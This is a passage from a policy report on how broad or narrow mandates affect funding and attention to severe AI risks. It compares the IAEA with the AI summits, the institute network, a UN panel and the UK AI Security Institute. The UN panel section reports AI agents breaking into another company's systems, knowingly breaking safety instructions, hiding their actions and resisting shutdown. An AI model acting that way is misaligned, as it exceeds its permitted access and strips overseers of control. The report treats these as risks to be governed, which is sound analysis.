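Voluntary contributions make up 85% of the agency's planned resources for nuclear security, compared with 23% for verification. Nuclear security and human health have about the same total planned resources, but health gets more from the regular budget. A drop in donations could therefore easily leave the agency spending more on cancer and other diseases than on keeping nuclear material from terrorists.

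Inspections have fared much better. Verification had 36% of the regular budget in 2003 and has 39% in 2026, or about 36% without some shared administrative costs that the agency now charges to each programme. The spread into new subjects has therefore not reduced the share of dues that goes to inspections. But verification accounts for only 29% of all planned resources, because donors pay for so much of the other work.

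Funding for technical cooperation has not kept up with funding for inspections either. In 2004, the target for the aid fund equaled 73% of the regular budget for verification. In 2026, the core funding the agency expects for projects equals only 54% of the regular verification budget. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a target and the other an expected amount, and the agency has changed its accounting. Still, it suggests that supporters of inspections have not had to match every increase in inspection funding with an equal increase in aid.

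The newer programmes overlap somewhat with the older ones. Hospitals that receive radiotherapy machines also need training in radiation safety, and the agency's safety staff contribute to Rays of Hope. Verification seems unlikely to benefit in the same way, because cancer treatment does little to help an inspector find undeclared uranium. The main benefit to inspections therefore has to come through political support.

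### Frozen budgets and late payments

That support currently looks unreliable. The secretariat proposed raising the 2026 and 2027 budgets in line with its costs, which it expected to grow by 3.8% a year. Member states instead agreed to keep the regular budget at its 2025 level of €442.1 million. If costs rise as forecast, the 2027 budget will buy about 7% less than the 2025 one. The operating budgets for verification (€171.4 million) and for safety and security combined (€42.8 million) are also the same in all three years.

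Members are also failing to pay on time. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) report in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that the United States and China together owe 45% of the annual budget and have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the director general, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received large payments soon. The EU supports increasing the agency's cash reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, enough for about a month.

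The bargain persuaded governments to approve budgets but didn't make them pay, which is a serious problem for the argument that a broad mandate brings secure funding. The United States led the push for larger inspection budgets, and China benefited from the shielding arrangements for years, so both gained from the bargain. The agency might be in even worse trouble if it offered only inspections, but no comparable inspection-only nuclear agency exists to test this.

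The crisis fits Lall's account better. The agency has little independent income, since governments' dues provide over 98% of its regular budget. It also customarily agrees budgets by consensus, so individual governments have considerable leverage when they withhold agreement. But Lall found that technical work protects organisations from interference, and few governments can redo the agency's laboratory analyses. Lall's sample consists largely of aid, health and development bodies, so we can't infer from it how strong this protection is for nuclear inspectors.

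### Does promotion compromise inspection?

Another worry is that promoting nuclear technology could weaken oversight of it. The United States separated its nuclear regulator from its promoter in the 1970s, and Carrigan's research on US agencies suggests that competing functions can harm performance. IAEA officials who need governments' goodwill for aid and reactor projects might hesitate to accuse those governments of breaking the rules. Training in nuclear science could also give a country skills for building a weapon.

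The agency presents safeguards and technical cooperation as parts of the same mission, because checking how countries use nuclear technology allows it to spread safely. It also points out that legal agreements oblige it to inspect, whereas it provides technical cooperation when members request it. In principle, inspectors cannot do fewer checks on a country just because it uses a lot of technical cooperation. But officials still have discretion over how hard to press an uncooperative government and when to take a dispute to the Board.

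The agency's budget gives little support to the charge that it favors promoting nuclear technology over inspections. Verification received about three-quarters of the increase planned in 2003, whereas we would expect such a bias to shift money from inspections to promotion. The agency could still be lenient in individual cases, since good funding doesn't guarantee that inspectors will be firm.

The agency's public criticism of Iran is also evidence that the agency is not timid. In November 2025 Grossi told the Board that Iran had yet to provide a required report on the nuclear sites damaged in military attacks that June (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors had not carried out verification at any of those sites. But Iran is an easy case in one respect, because powerful members wanted the agency to be tough. A dispute with a government that paid much of the agency's budget or had strong allies on the Board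 would be a harder test. The case also shows a limit of comparing budgets, since more money would not have got inspectors into sites that Iran kept closed.

Promoting nuclear power can affect inspections even if officials are completely impartial, because it adds to the inspectors' work. The agency already applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material and expects much more as countries pursue commitments to triple nuclear power capacity. If the work grew by only 2% a year while the verification budget stayed frozen, the money available for each unit of work would fall by about 11% between 2025 and 2027, after allowing for rising costs. The agency is responsible for only part of this growth, because governments have their own reasons to build reactors and pay far more towards them than it does. But its staff also help countries start nuclear power programmes, and the inspection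 budget does not automatically grow when they succeed.

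## More countries, more subjects: the AI summits and the network of institutes

The IAEA has gained 20 members in ten years. The international AI summits have grown much faster. In November 2023, 28 countries endorsed the first summit's declaration, and in February 2026, 90 endorsed the fourth's. Over that period, governments stopped mentioning catastrophe in the declarations. A summit has no laboratory or permanent staff, so its declaration is the closest thing it has to a mandate. The technical cooperation that came out of the first two summits takes place in a separate network of government institutes, which still has its original ten members.

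### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The UK held the first summit at Bletchley Park to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse them or if they do not do what people intend. Cybersecurity and biotechnology worried them most. But the declaration also covered bias, privacy, public services and help for developing countries, so the agenda was fairly broad from the start.

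On the second day a smaller group agreed on a statement on testing models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group's members as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China had endorsed the main declaration but was not in this group.

The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration at the next summit, in May 2024, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They promised to cooperate on safety research and added innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety.

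France and India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025. Its statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) deals mostly with access to AI, innovation, jobs, energy use and closing the gap between rich and poor countries. A year later India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first of these summits in the Global South (Nolan, 2026). Its agenda had seven "chakras", or pillars, and it closed with the New Delhi Declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2026).

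| Summit | Endorsers | Main subjects | Uses of "risk" | Severe risks mentioned | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Frontier safety, with rights and development | 18 | Catastrophic harm, misuse, loss of control | Support a research network on frontier safety; meet again |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries, EU | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Not counted | Developers' "particular responsibility" for frontier AI | Support safety institutes and link them |
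| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | Access, innovation, jobs, energy | 1 | None | A platform for public-interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, EU, a UN farming fund | Access, growth, skills, science, energy, security | 0 | None | Voluntary platforms, principles and guides |

The endorser counts come from the lists published with each declaration, and they kept changing. Climate Action later counted 61 countries for Paris, and Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported the New Delhi figure two days after the declaration.

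The fourth column counts every use of "risk" or "risks" in the body of a declaration, including in compounds such as "risk-based". Length explains little of the drop from 18 to 1, since the Bletchley text is less than twice as long as the Paris text. The single use in the Paris text concerns false or misleading information.

This measure is crude, because several of the 18 uses at Bletchley refer to AI risks in general, and governments can discuss severe risks under other names. The Paris statement uses the word "safety" four times, mostly in a passage praising the two earlier summits. The New Delhi declaration uses neither "safe" nor "safety", and its closest phrase is "potential security aspects". A declaration is also a poor record of what people discussed. For example, the network of institutes held discussions at the New Delhi summit, but the declaration does not mention them.

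### Who dropped the warnings?

Some critics thought Paris had neglected the dangers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and the UK refused to sign the statement, but for different reasons. The British government said the statement did too little on national security and on the practical side of global governance. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, so the United States was hardly objecting to the reduced focus on safety.

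Supporters of the wider agenda point first to the countries that Bletchley did little for. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a speech in Paris that most developing nations were "left out in the cold" and warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry chaired the working group on governance that prepared for the Paris summit. The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations for seven months. Singh and Verdier say in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group deliberately took "a broad lens", from technical standards to ethics guidelines.

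A stronger version of this argument is that countries without frontier laboratories had no reason to attend a summit only about severe risks. Their governments have no frontier developer to regulate and few specialists to send, but AI's effects on schools, jobs and electricity bills matter to all of them. The same vote-trading argument explains why the IAEA combines inspections with aid.

The Bletchley declaration complicates this argument, because Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and Indonesia all endorsed it even though it centred on frontier risks. They got some things in return, including passages on development and on helping poorer countries build AI skills. The number of signatures also depends on whom a host invites, so we can't tell how many of the 90 countries would have signed a Bletchley-style text in 2026.

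The newcomers also cannot have removed the warnings by themselves. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 26 also endorsed the one from New Delhi, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. The US and the UK had already refused to sign in Paris, and any of the 26 could have refused to sign in New Delhi without a sentence about catastrophic harm, but none did.

The Seoul summit supports the same conclusion, because the agenda began to change before the membership grew. Innovation and inclusivity became goals equal to safety there, even though the leaders' declaration had far fewer endorsers than Bletchley's, all of them governments that had joined the talks on safety testing.

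The hosts' interests probably explain more of the shift than the number of countries does. France and India both wanted investment and a larger share of the AI industry, and each could set the agenda for its own summit. A new US administration had also taken office three weeks before the Paris summit. Because there were only four summits, and hosts, members and presidents changed between them, nobody can properly separate these causes.

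### Money, obligations and attention

If a wider agenda wins political support, the extra signatures should have brought something useful for work on severe risks. They came with a lot of money, but it was for other purposes. Nolan reported a $200 billion boost for India, and NewsX quoted the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw as saying that infrastructure commitments at the summit exceeded $250 billion. This infrastructure may be very good for India, but it does not fund tests of whether a model can help build a weapon. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration includes a sum for safety research.

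The New Delhi Declaration also placed no obligations on its signatories. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times, describing initiatives that range from a charter on spreading AI more widely to guidance on retraining workers. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding either, but governments at least used it to set themselves an agenda for frontier risk.

The most specific promises came from companies. In Seoul, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish, before the Paris summit, plans for managing severe risks. The deadline seems to have had some effect, since Meta and Microsoft both published such plans that February. Governments did much less to follow up. In Seoul, leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of frontier developers and agreed to "note" the commitments, according to the copy of the declaration from the Prime Minister of Canada.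 Governments noted them again in Paris, but in New Delhi they referred only to "industry-led voluntary measures". Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration assigned anyone to check whether the companies had kept their word. Legislators have made some of these commitments compulsory. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk.

The International AI Safety Report has lasted better. It reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, and its interim edition came out in time for the Seoul summit. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who leads the project, writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that more than 70 experts contributed, 32 of them nominated by governments and international bodies. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly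 before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. Another edition came out in 2026.

The report covers a broad range of safety subjects, from biased output and disinformation to economic upheaval, environmental damage and loss of control. At governments' request, it makes no policy recommendations. Despite this breadth, the danger of losing control made the news when Bengio presented the full report in Paris. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) led with his warning that the race between companies could have harmful effects. The statement governments issued a few days later did not mention the report.

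The report continued even as the most severe risks it covered became less prominent in the declarations. It had its own chair, secretariat and contributing experts, so it did not depend on each new host choosing the same theme. But nobody had to act on it, and an agenda with less room for severe risks may have made it easier to ignore.

### The network of institutes

Leaders in Seoul also agreed to connect their countries' new AI safety institutes. The UK government's *Global leaders agree first international network of AI safety institutes* described the aim as a common understanding of AI safety, with compatible research, standards and testing. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, which chaired it. The same group had met on safety testing at Bletchley, except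 that Kenya was new and Germany and Italy were no longer included. China was again not a member.

The network had few members, but it did not focus only on severe risks. Its first funding announcement was for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound and video made by AI, according to the 2024 fact sheet on the network's launch from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute. Governments and charities promised more than $11 million for work on harms such as fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children. About a third of that was to come from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled the following year. These harms are serious and already common, but few would count as catastrophic even under California's definition.

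The members also adopted a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, based partly on the Bletchley Declaration and the commitments companies made in Seoul. The statement is more relevant to catastrophic risk, although it consists of general principles, such as that assessments should be transparent and reproducible.

The joint tests started with easy subjects. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model made things up instead of sticking to the material it was given. They aimed to learn how to test together, and found that small differences in method could change the results.

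Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second test, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). By July 2025 the network had finished a third test, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's AISI led the other part, on cybersecurity. Of the subjects in the three tests, cybersecurity is closest to severe-risk work. The US is not listed as a participant in the second or third test, though American officials attended the network's meeting that July.

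In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by the UK. Members wanted it to concentrate on the science of measuring AI, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). As the title of Hersey and Yoo's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (2025) indicates, others had already done the same. The British and American institutes had both renamed themselves earlier that year.

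In this report's terms, this was closer to substitution than to broadening. Members replaced a subject, safety, with a method, measurement, which they can apply to almost any subject. Good measurement is useful for severe risks too. The network finished its first guidance for outside testers in 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes what it covers. One part deals with elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can during a test. If testers do this badly, they may wrongly conclude that a model can't help with a cyberattack. The Canadian institute has published separate advice on which results to share and which to withhold, such as details of tests on biological or nuclear hazards.

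Whether the guidance helps with severe risks depends on what the members choose to measure. The guidance is for testers with "a wide spectrum of needs", and a government could use all of it to test a tax office's chatbot.

The new name may also have helped keep the Americans in. Their testing center, then called CAISI, hosted the San Diego meeting and contributed to the consensus on testing methods. In its account of the network, NIST (2026) promised that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". A technical group would be much less useful without the country that has most of the leading AI companies, so members may have been willing to give up a word in the title to keep the United States. If so, they kept an important member's support by dropping the stated purpose while keeping much of the work. Defenders of broad mandates usually expect to win support by adding to the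 mandate.

### A broad UN panel that chose a severe risk

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which had a broad mandate from the start. Its 40 experts come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. They write annual reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may describe policy choices but not prescribe them. The mandate excludes military uses. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

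The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers seven areas, including science and health, the economy, human rights and democracy, and culture and child safety. No area is devoted solely to severe risks, so a reader who saw only the table of contents would expect the panel to pay them little attention.

Yet the panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Its experts wrote that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and Rudaw reported their finding that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The Reuters story, by Le Poidevin, began with the lack of any guarantee against catastrophic harm.

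In September the panel published its first short report on a single topic, loss of control. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions that researchers had long warned about were present at once: the agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let them do so. The panel said the immediate lesson was about basic security failures, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

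This is good evidence that a body with a broad mandate can still put severe risks first. The panel also reached more governments than Bletchley did. Its July report was the starting point for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, which drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

However, Bengio had been warning about loss of control for years before the panel existed, and the break-in made the subject hard to avoid, so the broad mandate doesn't deserve credit for the choice of topic. The panel's design probably helped, because its members choose their own topics for short reports, the secretariat does not direct their scientific work, and the findings need no approval from the UN. A summit declaration, by contrast, needs the agreement of every government that signs it. The panel is also very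 new, and a different event may be attracting attention by the time its next annual report is due, for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

Two competing plans for 2027 show how far governments still disagree about the agenda. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. Under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", its two priorities are AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and AI that people can trust, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). The second priority could include severe risks, but it doesn't guarantee that the summit will address them. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge and expects to spend almost six million francs. It also wants to emphasise the participation of developing countries.

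The British plan is narrower. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In a speech on 30 November, he called this agreement the "Manchester Compact" and said its central principle was that humans must always keep control over AI systems. The speech was partly a response to briefings from AISI and the heads of AI companies. Burnham said AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement.

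The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Second, developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should be a force for good, used for science and medicine and kept away from criminals. The first three return to the concerns raised at Bletchley and go further on disclosure and outside checks. The fourth is broad enough to include something other governments want.

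No government has yet agreed to any of this. The UK intends to seek the international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of Parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. Because the law would come second, Britain could have neither an agreement nor a law if the talks fail or drag on.

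The G20 is a sensible place to try, because it includes both the US and China and has far fewer members than the New Delhi list. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both countries on board. They have both endorsed two of the four summit declarations, those from Bletchley and New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration contained no commitments on severe risks, and the Bletchley declaration, which mentioned control, predates the change of government in Washington.

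## The UK institute: narrower wording, more money and new requests

The British plan for the G20 draws on advice from AISI, which is part of the UK's technology department. Since November 2023 ministers have changed AISI's mandate, promised it more money and asked it for new kinds of work. Few other AI bodies offer as direct a test of how changing a mandate affects work on severe risks. But ministers made these changes while alarm about AI was growing, so the effects of the mandate are hard to separate from those of the alarm.

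### A founding remit from bias to loss of control

AISI took over only one of the Frontier AI Taskforce's three jobs, so in 2023 it began with a narrower mandate than its predecessor.

That mandate still covered a lot. The UK government gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI would test advanced systems, do its own research and share information. The government planned tests in four areas:

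- **Misuse:** whether AI helps people commit cybercrime, work with dangerous biology or chemistry, acquire weapons or spread disinformation.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased output, damage to democracy and trust, and systemic discrimination.
- **Safeguards:** how easily an attacker can get round a system's protections.
- **Loss of control:** whether AI can deceive its operators, copy itself, adapt to attempts to stop it, or help build more powerful AI.

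A mission to avoid surprise has no obvious limit, since almost any effect of AI could surprise somebody. The government also let AISI adjust its activities within the mission, so managers could move staff between areas without a new mandate. But AISI's powers were limited. It would not regulate companies, declare a system safe or decide whether a company could release one, and companies would share information with it voluntarily.

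The government's reasons for creating a state body applied to some of these areas better than to others. It argued that only governments could run national security tests, which require very sensitive knowledge. It also wanted AISI to focus on research that universities and companies could not or would not do. A university can study biased output without security clearance, but it can't easily test whether a model helps with a biological weapon. Someone who wanted AISI to drop its work on bias could therefore have cited its founding document.

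### What changed in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name in the week of the Paris summit. In a written statement of 24 February, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He added that AISI's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, subjects his department dealt with elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

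| Subject | Tests planned in 2023 | Kyle's statement in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Help with biology, chemistry and acquiring weapons | Named as a focus |
| Cyber | Help with cybercrime | Named as a focus |
| Loss of control and alignment | Deception, self-copying, resisting intervention, building stronger AI | Mentioned as a possible risk from "the models themselves" |
| Other crime | Not listed separately | Fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team |
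| Societal effects | Six kinds of harm, plus disinformation | Bias, discrimination and free speech set aside |

Kyle set aside biased output and systemic discrimination, two of the six societal harms on the 2023 list. He did not mention the other four (psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, and damage to democracy and trust) as part of AISI's work, so it became unclear whether the mandate still covered them. Freedom of speech had never been on the list.

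In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that ministers had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope. He doubted that anyone else in government had a plan to deal with it. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that the largest internet platforms would be left to decide what data goes into AI models.

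The change is still better described as a substitution than a broadening, since AISI lost some subjects and gained others. But it can reasonably be called a broadening, because AISI gained a team, a partner ministry and new subjects, including crimes such as fraud that the government had not listed in 2023. Kyle also wanted AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

Birtwistle also made a political argument for breadth. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn public opinion against AI. This resembles the claim that everyday work wins support for severe-risk work, but Birtwistle was talking about support for the technology rather than for AISI, and a public that distrusts AI might well want more spent on testing it.

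### Did the work change?

Kyle insisted that AISI's work "won't change". This is wrong about the mandate, because societal impacts had been one of AISI's four areas of testing. He may still be right about its operational scope if managers had already put most of their staff on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In that case, he was only bringing the wording into line with what they did. Checking this would require a breakdown of AISI's staff by subject before and after the change.

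The effect on severe-risk work depends on which task replaced which. Bias and averted catastrophes are both hard to measure. Crime is easier to measure because police forces count frauds, and a powerful ministry wants results. Suppose, as in the earlier staff-day illustration, that managers got a credit of 0.5 each for bias and prevention, and so split 100 days evenly between them. If crime replaces bias and earns a credit of 1, prevention falls from 50 days to 20, even though the number of tasks has not changed.

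If managers kept to that split, the 80 days spent on crime would also have to do 30 days' worth of prevention to make up the loss, or about three-eighths of a day's worth per day. Some overlap is likely, because fraudsters and would-be bioterrorists both have to get round a model's safeguards, and research on stronger safeguards helps against both. But fraud research does not supply the biologists needed to test whether a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen. The new team's remit is also vague. The Independent described it as including chemical weapons and cyberattacks, while Kyle spoke of "a range of crime and security issues". If the team does work on chemical weapons, a count of "crime" staff would include people doing severe-risk work.

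A count of AISI's papers by main danger before and after February 2025 may not reliably show whether its research focus changed. Research takes months, so many papers from the spring of 2025 would reflect decisions made under the old name. A paper on breaking safeguards could count as biology, cyber or crime, depending on the example it uses. If AISI stopped publishing on biology, it might have abandoned the subject or become more careful about what it made public.

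Much of AISI's most useful work would not appear in such a count. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. They also mention Inspect, its free software for running tests, which several other national institutes and independent testers now use. Under its founding plan, AISI also hosted the secretariat for Bengio's international report, which does not count as an AISI paper.

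Ministers have publicised AISI's security work more than its other work. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems. AISI tested it, according to the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026). AISI also led the cybersecurity half of the institutes' third joint test. These examples show that AISI kept working on at least one severe risk after it was renamed. They can't show how most of its staff spend their time, because ministers have reason to mention cyber work, which voters understand.

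### The money announced in October 2026

In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI to pay for testing, research and the development of technical standards. The announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), does not state the period this money covers, although it lists separate funding for studying AI's effect on jobs as £10 million per year.

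AISI's annual increase depends on how long it takes to spend the £120 million. The increase would be £120 million if AISI spent it all in one year, £40 million a year over three years, or £24 million a year over five. Headline totals can mislead when they cover several years. For example, in the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, ministers promised the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for data science and AI, a "£50 million package" that covered five years, or £10 million a year.

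For the same reason, we can't compare the £120 million directly with the £100 million that the taskforce received in 2023. The £100 million launched a new body, while the £120 million adds to an existing body's budget. Between the two, the government announced other sums that are easy to mistake for AISI's budget. The Prime Minister's Office refers to £200 million from the last spending review, but this covered AI testing together with cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI also runs a £5 million Challenge Fund, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, but that money goes to outside researchers rather than AISI's own staff.

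The £120 million was part of a larger security package. The table combines the Treasury's figures with two items from Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*: the agent unit and the money for public services.

| Item | £ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing, research and technical standards |
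| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Using AI agents for cyber defence |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Detecting and responding to AI agents that escape their controls |
| Cybersecurity in public services | 24 | Protecting hospitals, schools and councils |
| Total | 479 | |

The total is close to the Prime Minister's Office's figure of £500 million for the Budget's spending on AI testing and cyber defence. AISI received a quarter of it. The largest item includes £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, whereas AISI's work on biology examines whether AI models help people create them. Comparing only AISI's budgets would therefore miss most of the new money for severe risks.

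Ministers funded several of these jobs separately instead of giving them all to AISI, so AISI's managers don't have to choose between testing models and scanning power stations for weak passwords. But the bodies may now compete for the same specialists. It is also unclear whether the agent unit, whose job is close to AISI's work on loss of control, will sit inside AISI. If it does, the £40 million will increase AISI's budget, but AISI will also have to respond to emergencies, such as an AI agent loose in a hospital's computers, and these will take priority over research.

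OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice its public funding. Credits cost the companies less than their list price, and the lab can't use them to pay salaries. They also make the lab dependent on two companies whose models AISI tests. AISI is a separate body, so it won't necessarily test their models less strictly, but ministers now have another reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

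These sums do not support the claim that a wider agenda attracts more money. AISI received its increase 20 months after ministers dropped bias from its remit, and ministers presented the money as spending on security. But the sums also don't show that the narrower wording caused the increase. In those 20 months the UK changed its prime minister, and OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems. Healey might have offered just as much to an institute that still worked on bias.

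More money may not bring a matching increase in skilled work either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise AISI for attracting leading technical people even though it pays less than private companies. If it has to raise salaries to keep them, part of any budget increase will go to existing staff.

### When the White House asked companies to hold back models

AISI needs access to new models as well as money, and Parliament cannot simply vote to provide that access. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems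 before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already withheld a newer model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. The company said only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI had tested the original Mythos only months earlier.

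The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American companies could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between two newspaper reports. AISI probably waited longer for some models, since Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report. The reversal allowed companies to share models but did not require them to.

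AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. It relies on the goodwill of the companies and, as the episode showed, of the American government. Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but neither its budget nor its new name protected its access. Kyle had presented the security remit as a basis for working closely with companies and allies, but the White House cited security as its reason for wanting AISI to wait.

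A delay of 17 days matters because testing before release gives a company the chance to fix a dangerous flaw before criminals can use the model. If AISI gets access only after release, it can still warn the public and the government, but it can no longer prevent the first misuse.

Changing this would take legislation, and the government wants an international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law. A British law could perhaps require companies to submit new models before selling them in the UK. But if the White House objected, a company would have to choose which government to obey, and it would probably choose the one where it has its headquarters. Companies also influence what outsiders may publish. At a parliamentary hearing in November, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

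This dependence weakens both main claims about broad mandates. A wider remit might win AISI more support in British ministries, and a narrower one might leave more specialists to work on severe risks, but neither would have given it access to Mythos 5.1.

### The directors' letter

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks. AISI published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

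The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

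The directors' letter to the prime minister is the strongest sign that AISI still works on loss of control. In 2023 the government said that AISI might track whether AI could help create more powerful systems. Kyle left this out of his list of examples in 2025, but the security wording didn't stop AISI's directors from warning about it 21 months later. We can't tell from one letter how many people AISI has working on the problem, or whether it would have had more under the old remit.

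The letter also reached Burnham, who as prime minister could act on it. He told the committee that his new position on AI came from AISI, the companies and other leaders, and he credited Rishi Sunak with founding AISI. The companies were worried too, so AISI does not deserve all the credit for changing his mind. But a government with its own specialists can judge whether the companies' warnings are sound, which was part of the case for founding AISI.

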